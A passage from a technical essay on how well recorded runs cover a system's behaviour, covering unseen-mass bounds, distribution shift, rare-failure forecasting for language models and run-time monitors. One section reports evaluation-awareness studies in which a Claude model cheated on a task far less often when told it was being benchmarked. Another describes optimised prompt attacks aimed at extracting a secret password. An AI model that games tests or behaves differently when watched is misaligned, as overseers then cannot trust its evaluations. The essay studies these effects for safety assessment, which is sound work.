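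The output is the number of the region that contains $x$. Region 1 covers 1/2 to 1, region 2 covers 1/4 to 1/2, and so on down to region 5, which covers everything from 0 to 1/16. Each run starts at a point chosen uniformly at random.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.001$ and each run records a single step, giving two outputs. A run includes the jump from region 5 to region 1 only if it starts at or below 0.001, which has probability 0.001. The probability that none of a thousand such runs includes the jump is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$.

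In longer runs, a larger starting value has time to shrink to the threshold. Each extra output doubles the range of starting values that lead to the jump:

| Outputs per run | Chance that one run shows the jump | Chance that 1,000 runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 |

Even a run that starts at 1 falls below 0.001 after ten halvings, and the jump follows on the next step. That makes 12 outputs, so every run of this length contains the jump, except for runs from a set of starting points that has probability zero.

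Suppose engineers record a thousand single steps and miss the jump. Their abstraction leads from region 1 down to region 5 and stays there. A model checker would report that the system never returns to region 1, although it returns every ten steps. If the engineers test the frozen abstraction on another thousand single steps, they again have a 37% chance of missing the jump, which would give them a bound of 0.003. That bound is correct for single steps, since each has a 0.001 chance of showing the jump, but the abstraction is certain to be wrong about a run of 12 outputs.

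The risk over twelve outputs cannot be found by adding up the 0.001 risk for each of the eleven steps, which would give about 1%. That sum assumes that each step starts from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The first state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but later states are not, because halving pushes them towards the threshold. In a follow-up on systems with control inputs, *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) point out that an earlier method by other researchers has the same flaw. It chains together single steps sampled uniformly, which violates the assumptions behind its own bound.

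A bound on unseen mass applies only to runs as long as the recorded ones. If engineers restart the cruise controller for each recording and stop after ten seconds, even a million recordings will not show its hold mode, which starts only after thirty seconds of standstill. Those recordings would support a bound of three in a million on the probability of unseen behaviour in the next ten-second run, but no bound for a drive home in heavy traffic.

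To extend the bound to longer runs, engineers must know something about the system's dynamics. For the halving system with $\lambda = 0.01$, nine outputs are enough for every sequence to appear that will ever appear, so a bound for nine outputs holds for runs of any length. Coppola and colleagues recorded 10,000 runs of this version and set $\beta = 10^{-12}$:

| Outputs per run | Runs needed to show all six sequences | Bound on unseen mass | Applies to |
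|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.0048 | Runs of two outputs |
| 9 | 1 | 0.00347 | Runs of any length |

These bounds are cautious, since all six possible sequences appeared in the recordings and the true unseen mass was therefore zero. Testing on 10,000 fresh runs and finding no new sequences would give a bound of 0.0028 at the same extreme confidence, so using the recordings both to build and to test the abstraction loosens the bound only slightly here.

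Coppola and colleagues can also extend the bound for stable linear systems if they know how quickly the state settles. For a neural controller with memory, engineers would need to know the longest time any regime takes to appear, which they rarely know for regimes they have not seen.

### The present state of such guarantees

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, survey a few hundred articles on verifying systems from data. They sort the guarantees into three kinds. The first kind is statistical, including scenario bounds, and holds with a stated confidence. The second relies on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. If engineers know that limit, each recorded state also gives information about its neighbours. The third uses structural knowledge, for example that a larger state always leads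 to a larger next state.

The last two kinds can cover unrecorded states, but only if the assumed limit or structure is right. A controller that switches abruptly between regimes may have a very high Lipschitz limit or none, and then each recording covers almost none of the states around it.

Samari and colleagues also note that the resources needed to build a finite abstraction typically grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The speech recogniser from the first section has 2,048 state variables, so splitting each into just two intervals would give $2^{2048}$ boxes. Researchers can reduce the number of variables first, as Du and colleagues did, but a guarantee for the reduced system applies to the original only if they can also bound the error of the reduction. There are fewer results for systems that behave randomly at every step than for deterministic ones.

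### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

All the methods so far record only whether something happened. If an engineer can also measure how close each run came to a particular failure, a small sample provides more information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models, which may answer a few thousand test queries before release and billions afterwards.

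A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability $p$ as the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. It can be one in a million for a query that has never produced a bad answer. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and look at the highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the fraction of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

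$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line $\log p = as + b$ to the ten highest scores, where $p$ is the fraction of queries that score above $s$, and extend it to higher scores. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\log n + b)/a$.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure.

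Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test in which nothing went wrong gives no estimate of the worst elicitation probability.

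Measuring very small probabilities takes many samples per query. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce this number by repeatedly shifting sampling toward partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. Their method, like the forecast, needs a definition of the event beforehand. Good-Turing estimation works without one, so it can detect a regime that nobody thought to look for, provided that the regime's states get a new label.

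The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the test set must contain the kinds of query that produce the highest scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to the other 70%. But the set consists of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, and a random split puts some version of nearly every query on both sides. The forecasts were therefore hardly ever tested on a new kind of request.

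Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts flagged as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times lower than the highest score among 2,050 others.

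They say this can happen because the line may bend beyond the range of the test scores, or because the test set may lack a rare kind of input. To study the second reason, they built an experiment in which a model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by a computer, and the rest were milder. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of the optimised attacks about 87% of the time, and the line then describes only the mild prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one optimised attack about 94% of the time.

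The same problem arises with hold. Scores from ordinary braking may contain no information about it, in which case fitting a better curve won't improve the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. They trained it so that its worst scores would lie on the line fitted to a small sample, which cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. But the training used large sets of prompts that included the rare attacks, so someone had to know about that kind of input first.

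## What distribution shift does to coverage estimates

A bound on unseen mass applies only to the probability distribution that produced the recordings. Suppose engineers recorded the cruise controller on 10,000 motorway drives and estimated an unseen mass of 0.001, so about one in 1,000 further motorway drives would show something the diagram lacks. A taxi firm then buys the car and drives it in the city, where traffic may cause long standstills on most trips. The engineers can't bound how often this happens from the motorway recordings alone. They also need to know how much the city drives differ from the motorway drives.

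### The total variation bound

Let $P$ be the distribution of runs during recording and $Q$ the distribution in operation. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any single event:

$$d(P,Q) = \max_A \,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. Now let $U$ be the event that a run contains behaviour absent from the recordings. No event's probability can differ by more than $d$, and therefore

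$$Q(U) \le P(U) + d(P,Q)$$

Even a small physical change can make $d$ large. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, simulated an F-16 aircraft that starts at about 1,000 feet and 650 feet per second, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. They then lowered the average altitude by 2 feet and raised the average speed by 1 foot per second. From samples, they estimated a total variation distance of about 0.129. (The exact value for these two normal distributions is about 0.11, so the estimate was slightly high.)

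With an old unseen mass of 0.001, a shift of this size gives

$$Q(U) \le 0.001 + 0.129 = 0.130$$

The limit rises from one run in 1,000 to about one in eight. Recording more under the old conditions would barely lower it, because even if the unseen mass under those conditions were zero, the limit would still be 0.129.

This worst case would occur only if the new conditions moved 0.129 of the probability from familiar runs to unseen ones. A two-foot change in altitude probably does not do this, but the distance between the two distributions is not enough to rule it out.

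The inequality is more useful when engineers know how the starting conditions will change but have not yet run the system under them. If they already have many runs from the new conditions, they don't need it, because they can test the frozen abstraction on those runs. If the aircraft and its controller stay the same, the distance between the resulting flights cannot exceed the distance between the starting conditions. This argument would fail if an actuator were worn, because the same start would then lead to a different flight.

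### What robust conformal methods add

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to set a limit on the next run's score. Engineers score each run, for example by how far a predictor overestimated the system's safety margin. They sort the $K$ recorded scores in ascending order and use the one at position $(K+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, as the limit, where $\delta$ is the failure probability they will accept. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$.

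In the F-16 example, the aircraft must stay above 100 feet and, whenever it is below 300 feet, fly no faster than 650 feet per second. Partway through each flight, a neural network predicts the rest, and conformal prediction uses that prediction to set a lower limit on the safety margin. With 700 recorded flights and $\delta = 0.2$, the method uses the 561st smallest score. When Lindemann and colleagues tested the limit on flights from the shifted starting conditions, it held less often than the 80% guaranteed without the shift.

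Robust conformal prediction assumes that the shift is at most some number $\varepsilon$ and uses a higher score to allow for it. If $\varepsilon$ is a total variation distance, the general formula reduces to this position, again rounded up:

$$(K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.129$ the new limit is the 652nd smallest score, and it held in more than 80% of the shifted flights. The new limit is more cautious, and sometimes no limit exists. Lindemann and colleagues used $\delta = 0.05$ in the unshifted version of the example. With the shift, that target would require the 757th smallest score, but there are only 700 scores.

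For unseen mass, the robust method gives almost the same answer as the inequality. Suppose a run scores 1 if the abstraction rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the abstraction accepts all $K$ recorded runs, the smallest failure probability the method can guarantee is $\varepsilon + 1/(K+1)$, which is 0.1291 for 10,000 runs. The method is more useful for graded quantities such as a safety margin, where a stricter limit can compensate for some of the shift.

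The guarantee also requires a value for $\varepsilon$, which Lindemann and colleagues say engineers can estimate from data or treat as a tuning parameter. Estimating it requires samples from the new conditions. A common shortcut is to use a classifier to tell old runs from new ones, but its success rate gives only a lower bound on the distance, and the guarantee requires an upper bound. Treating $\varepsilon$ as a tuning parameter means choosing how large a shift to protect against.

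Bounds based on other distances also require a limit on the size of the shift. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) extends scenario bounds to shifts in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A two-foot shift is small by this measure, but it can still move a state into another cell of a grid abstraction.

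Adaptive conformal prediction does without $\varepsilon$. It adjusts the accepted failure probability after every observation:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last limit failed and 0 if it held, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a failure lowers the next value by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005. The long-run failure rate is therefore about one in 20, whatever the shift. But the method reacts only after a failure, so it cannot give engineers a bound before they release the system.

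### Inputs that the recordings never contain

Sometimes only the frequencies of inputs change, while the system responds to each input as before. Engineers can then reweight the recordings. If it rained in 10% of the recorded drives and will rain in 40% of the new ones, each rainy recording gets a weight of 4 and each dry recording a weight of 2/3. Lindemann and colleagues describe a weighted form of conformal prediction for such cases, which avoids the worst-case penalty if the engineers know these ratios.

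Reweighting fails if the new conditions contain inputs that had zero probability during recording. Suppose 5% of the new drives include a traffic jam long enough to trigger hold, the recordings contain no such jam, and the other 95% of drives are like the old ones. No recording of a jam exists to give extra weight to. The total variation distance is 0.05, so the inequality limits the unseen mass to 0.051. If every jam triggers hold, the true value is

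$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.05095$$

This is almost the worst case. If every new drive contained such a jam, the distance would be 1 and the inequality would not rule out any value.

A few recordings from the new conditions are more useful here than many from the old ones. A hundred drives in the new conditions would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one jam, while another million drives in flowing traffic would include none.

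### Where the shift comes from

The most familiar cause of distribution shift is a new environment. Engineers often record a system in a simulator, but even a photorealistic simulator differs from reality, as Lindemann and colleagues note. Weather and traffic can also differ from anything in the recordings.

The test generator may also be unable to produce certain events. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an Android app with a flaw that shows only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer cannot generate a low-battery event, it will never find the flaw. A Good-Turing estimate from that campaign gives the chance that this fuzzer, or an attacker with a similar one, will find something new, but it does not cover failures on a phone whose battery runs down.

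Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not state how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience. A numerical threshold would make their decisions more consistent, but it would still cover only the events their fuzzer can generate. Böhme suggests research on combining estimates from fuzzers that explore separate parts of the input space, though a combined estimate would still leave out any event that none of them can produce.

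Operators can cause a shift by trusting the abstraction. Suppose the test drivers switched the cruise controller off whenever traffic grew dense, because they didn't know what it would do. Owners who have read the diagram expect the car to drive off with the traffic, so they leave the controller on, and it enters hold. The diagram, which was accurate for the test drivers, becomes inaccurate because owners rely on it. Lindemann and colleagues list a related open problem, which is that the coupling between a controller and the statistical model it plans with can shift the distribution.

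### Tests that the system can recognise

Some learned systems can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a language model flags 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests. The probability of a flag differs by 0.8, so the total variation distance between the test and real-use distributions is at least 0.8. A bound from test recordings would put almost no limit on the coverage gap in real use, although the model may behave the same in both settings.

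*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that this Anthropic model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic also looked for such awareness in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

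peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such effect on Claude Fable 5.2. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The 27-point drop puts the distance between Fable 5.2's two sets of runs at 0.27 or more, apart from sampling error. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But if the effect is general, an abstraction built from tests that announce themselves would make cheating look much rarer than it is.

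### Forced detours in a learned street map

An older experiment shows how a shift can expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The real map is a finite-state machine in which each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so a map with 4,580 intersections has about 21 million states.

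The models learned to predict the next turn in generated routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. These routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal next turns are weak evidence that it has a correct map. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

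"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" bases two tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. In the smallest automaton for a language, any two different states have at least one continuation that is possible from only one of them. That continuation may be many steps long, so a next-step test can miss it. The compression test takes two routes to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes to different states. Its recall score is the share of the continuations that truly distinguish the states that the model also treats as distinguishing.

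Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
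| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

If an engineer used the street map as an abstraction of one of these models, an illegal turn would reveal a coverage gap. The gap seems negligible on ordinary routes, where about 1% of the shortest-path model's routes are invalid, but the invalid share rises to 31% when detours occur at 1% of turns.

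The total variation bound fits this result well. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, so if the test routes are similar, at most about 32% of them meet a detour. The total variation distance is then at most 0.32, which limits the share of invalid routes to 33%. The measured share was 31%, so nearly every detour probably led to an invalid route. Detours harmed the third model less, probably because its random-walk training data already included many odd routes.

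Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. Two models looked similar on ordinary tests. After forced moves, however, the model trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly.

Later work has improved the scores but made them harder to interpret. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from deeper networks, though it tests them on routes of up to 50 steps instead of 100. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a model to predict several turns at once improved compression but slightly worsened one of the distinction scores.

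*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that its taxi model made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides when the test forced the least likely legal turn 75% of the time. Moving the destination farther away, while keeping the same routes to the shared intersection, cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. Yet in 99.8% of cases the model's internal state still encoded the correct intersection after both routes. A low compression score therefore does not prove that a model has failed to recognise the shared state. The test's long continuations can take the model into unfamiliar situations, where it stops tracking its position correctly.

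### When a shift does no harm

New conditions do not always enlarge the coverage gap. Suppose engineers recorded the cruise controller in summer and the car now drives in winter. The outside temperature alone might separate every old run from every new one, making the distance between the full runs 1. But if the controller still moves between cruise, follow and brake as before, the distance between the sequences of abstract states is 0 and the unseen mass is unchanged. Unseen behaviour depends only on those sequences, so engineers can use the distance between them in the inequality, and it is never larger than the distance between the full runs.

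In the main example of *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026), an agent searches an infinite grid for a goal and learns after each move only whether it got closer or farther away. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in one test, so the two sets of starting positions do not overlap. The agent's abstract state is its last few moves and their results.

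Four steps of history worked best. With one or two, the agent confused situations that required different moves. With more than four, some histories in the test had never appeared in training, and the agent had to move at random when it encountered them.

Mustakim and Lehnert also derive a formula for this effect. Suppose there are $m$ abstract states and the agent trains for $T$ steps. If every possible set of visiting frequencies is equally likely, independently for training and test, the expected share of test visits to abstract states missing from training is

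$$\frac{m-1}{T+m-1}$$

After 10,000 steps, this is 0.07% for eight abstract states and 50% for 10,000 abstract states. But the assumption implies that every abstract state has some chance of appearing in training, which is false for the "hold" state if no recorded drive can contain a long standstill. Mustakim and Lehnert describe a similar case in which a sign tells an agent to go left or right. An agent trained with both signs can start much farther from the goal and still go in the correct direction, but an agent that has only seen the right-pointing sign cannot learn what the left-pointing sign means.

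New concrete states must also behave like the old ones in the same abstract state. An abstraction that merges hold into brake fails this condition, and the estimated unseen mass does not reveal the failure.

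## Whether surprising behaviour concentrates in unseen regimes

Unseen mass measures how often a system will do something its abstraction lacks, but not how much that will matter. Engineers who worry about coverage gaps tend to assume that the worst surprises come from regimes nobody recorded. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Training constrains a system's behaviour mainly where there was training data.
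2. Engineers built the abstraction from the same data, or from similar data.
3. Operators form their expectations from the abstraction or from ordinary use.

If all three are true, a system in an unseen regime is less constrained and less predictable to the people who rely on it.

Surprising behaviour is not always unsafe. Behaviour is surprising if the operator did not expect it, and unsafe if it can cause harm. The hold regime surprises a driver who has read the diagram, but a car that stays still is usually harmless. A voice-controlled wheelchair that misrecognises one command in twenty is dangerous, though its regular user will not be surprised.

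Hold also shows how the argument can fail. If the controller learned it from unrecorded simulations, training did constrain the behaviour and only the recordings missed it, so the premise that the recordings resemble the training data is false. That premise fits the speech recogniser of Du and colleagues much better, because they recorded it on its own training data.

### An agent that ran past the coin

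The best-known evidence that training does not determine behaviour where data is missing comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging competently.

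Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the data gave no evidence for one over the other. The levels varied a great deal in other ways, but this did not help because the coin's position never changed. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the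 region containing the cheese was quite large.

Agents trained from different random starting weights made the same mistake, however, so the missing data did not make their behaviour random. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. When the data fit two rules equally well, the network's design and the training method still favour one. A few tests with the coin moved would have exposed the problem.

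An abstraction might not show the failure. Suppose engineers had summarised the CoinRun agent with the states run, jump and dodge. The agent still only ran, jumped and dodged in the test levels, so a state machine built from those states might well accept every test run. A gap appears only if the engineers also log the coin's position, because then "runs past the coin" is a transition that no training run contains.

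Later work has reduced the problem by changing what the agent learns from. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without reward information, did go for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels adversarially also helps. Systems other than small agents also fail in unusual conditions. Strong Go programs have lost to bizarre play, and a network with a perfect test score accepted malformed e-mail addresses.

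### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025; Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025).

According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and cars waited while the backlog grew.

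The rarely used behaviour, then, was to wait for a human's answer. Waymo introduced it as a precaution during early deployment and says it worked in smaller outages. This time, more cars sent requests at once. As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, every car gets a prompt reply. At 70, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait five minutes. A model built from one car's ordinary days would include the waiting state but show it ending quickly. It would omit the number of other cars in the queue, on which the length of the wait depends.

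The timing fits this explanation. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says that signals first went dark at noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual volume. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

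The city found the behaviour unsafe as well as surprising. A rule that was cautious for a single car had blocked streets when hundreds of cars followed it. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo contributed to a 40-minute ambulance delay. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

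The robotaxis' problems during the power outage may have been foreseeable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, as saying "This is not an edge case", since California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

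The outage therefore supports the premise about expectations better than the one about training. Residents were used to robotaxis that kept moving, and the cars behaved differently under a rare condition. But the company had designed the confirmation rule deliberately, and the 7,000 crossings show that the cars handled an unusual condition correctly most of the time.

Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports a different problem from November 2026, when several cars could not navigate flooded streets during a storm and held up traffic. News reports cover incidents like these but not the thousands of uneventful trips in odd conditions, so a collection of incidents cannot show how much riskier unfamiliar conditions are.

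### How a run-time monitor works

A better test is to score many runs for unfamiliarity and check whether the high-scoring ones fail more often. A run-time monitor computes such a score while the system operates, so it can warn engineers when the system enters a coverage gap they cannot close.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives a general definition for robots. Let $\tau_t$ be everything observed up to time $t$, and let $s(\tau_t)$ be a number that measures how far the run differs from successful ones. The monitor raises an alarm at the first moment when this number exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

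$$T_\delta = \inf\{\,t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\,\}$$

If runs can last at most $H$ steps, the false-alarm rate is the probability that a successful run has $T_\delta \le H$. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

*Outside the Box* (2019) builds its score from a layer inside an image classifier. For each class, it runs the network on training images, keeps the ones that the network classifies correctly, and draws boxes around the layer's outputs for those images. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the layer's output falls outside all the boxes for the class that the network predicts.

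Suppose the layer outputs two numbers. For correctly classified stop signs, the first was between 0.2 and 0.9 and the second between 1.1 and 1.6. If a new image that the network classifies as a stop sign gives 0.5 and 2.3, the monitor raises a warning because 2.3 is outside the second range. This check takes only a few comparisons, which is partly why *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes rather than more complicated shapes. But a box includes its corners, so the monitor would accept a low first number with a high second one even if no observed stop sign had that combination.

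A state abstraction can also serve as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the system enters an unknown state or makes an unknown transition. An abstraction made of clusters needs an extra rule before any state can count as unknown. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) adds a distance limit for clusters at the edge of the recorded data and treats a hidden state beyond that limit as a new abstract state. A cruise controller with such a monitor could warn the driver when it enters hold, if hold's hidden states lie far enough from brake's.

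Engineers also have to decide what happens after an alarm. In *SMARLA*, a safety monitor for game-like control tasks, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) consider either stopping the system or ignoring the unknown state and monitoring the rest. Stopping is the cautious choice for a robot arm but not for a car in the fast lane. A third option is to ask a human, but this can fail when one event sets off alarms across a fleet, as happened during the outage in San Francisco.

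### Do unfamiliar states predict failure?

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) introduced surprise adequacy, an early score for how unfamiliar an input is. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), it compares the neuron activity for a new input with the activity for the training data. One version estimates how likely the new activity pattern is, and the other measures its distance from the training patterns. The idea was that a good test input should be surprising, but not too surprising.

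A retraining experiment in the 2018 work used Dave-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Its squared error on images with a blacked-out patch was 0.421. Retraining on 100 inputs from the least surprising quarter of the range reduced the error to 0.059, and retraining on inputs from the full range reduced it to 0.055, so including more surprising inputs added little for this network.

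Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, reproduced parts of the original results on handwritten digits and made the computation up to 97% faster. They focused on how well the score detects inputs unlike the training data, which is different from predicting errors because a network may classify an odd-looking digit correctly.

Golshanrad and Faghih tested error prediction directly. They trained recurrent networks on handwritten digits and spoken commands, clustered the hidden states into small state machines, and tested the networks on altered inputs, such as rotated digits and sped-up speech. They then trained a decision tree to predict which answers would be wrong. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.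 The tree scored between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 when it used the grid-based states of Du and colleagues.

The tree's success had little to do with unseen states. Golshanrad and Faghih calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions:

| Feature of a run | Importance |
|---|---|
| Share of training runs ending in the same state that got the same answer | 0.777 |
| Number of those runs | 0.134 |
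| Transitions absent from the training data | 0.050 |
| Average probability of the transitions | 0.019 |
| States absent from the training data | 0.013 |
| Probability of the whole path | 0.006 |

The most useful warning sign by far was a familiar state in which the network had given different answers to different training inputs. New states and new transitions together accounted for about 6% of the total.

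However, that figure understates the danger of an unseen state. Importance here means information gain, which averages over all inputs, so a rare state gets a low score even if it always leads to an error. Golshanrad and Faghih separately tested inputs that ended in states where no training input had ended. In every network they tried, accuracy on these inputs differed significantly from overall accuracy, but so did accuracy on familiar combinations of state and answer.

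Zolfagharian and colleagues also found that a monitor could work without unseen states. Their method takes an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward for each available action, divides each by a number $d$, and rounds up to a whole number. Two situations share an abstract state if these whole numbers match for every action. In their simulated motorway, $d$ is 0.2, so Q-values of 1.03 and 1.15 both become 6, while 1.21 becomes 7. In a task where a cart balances a pole, a similar grouping reduced 424,962 recorded situations to 1,659 abstract states. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then estimates the risk of a safety violation from the abstract states visited so far.

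The monitor predicted violations accurately about halfway through a run, with few false alarms. Of the 2,200 ordinary runs of the cart in its training data, 215 were unsafe, so about one run in ten failed without any change in conditions. Zolfagharian and colleagues had the monitor ignore abstract states that were missing from its training data, because there were few of them and it could still classify the runs correctly. All of these runs took place in the simulator that had produced the training data, so ignoring them might work less well under a distribution shift.

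### Newer tests on language-model agents and robots

*LUNA* (2023), an early study of language models, compared three ways of grouping internal states, two types of model and twelve quality measures. It covered 180 configurations and three aspects of trustworthiness, and found that language models often need modelling methods designed for them. It recommended research on combining several measures.

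Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They built state machines from recordings of language-model agents, which complete tasks by calling tools such as a search or a file editor. Each type of action became one state, giving between 7 and 43 states for each of twelve datasets. They then replayed new runs through these machines and measured the share of steps they accepted.

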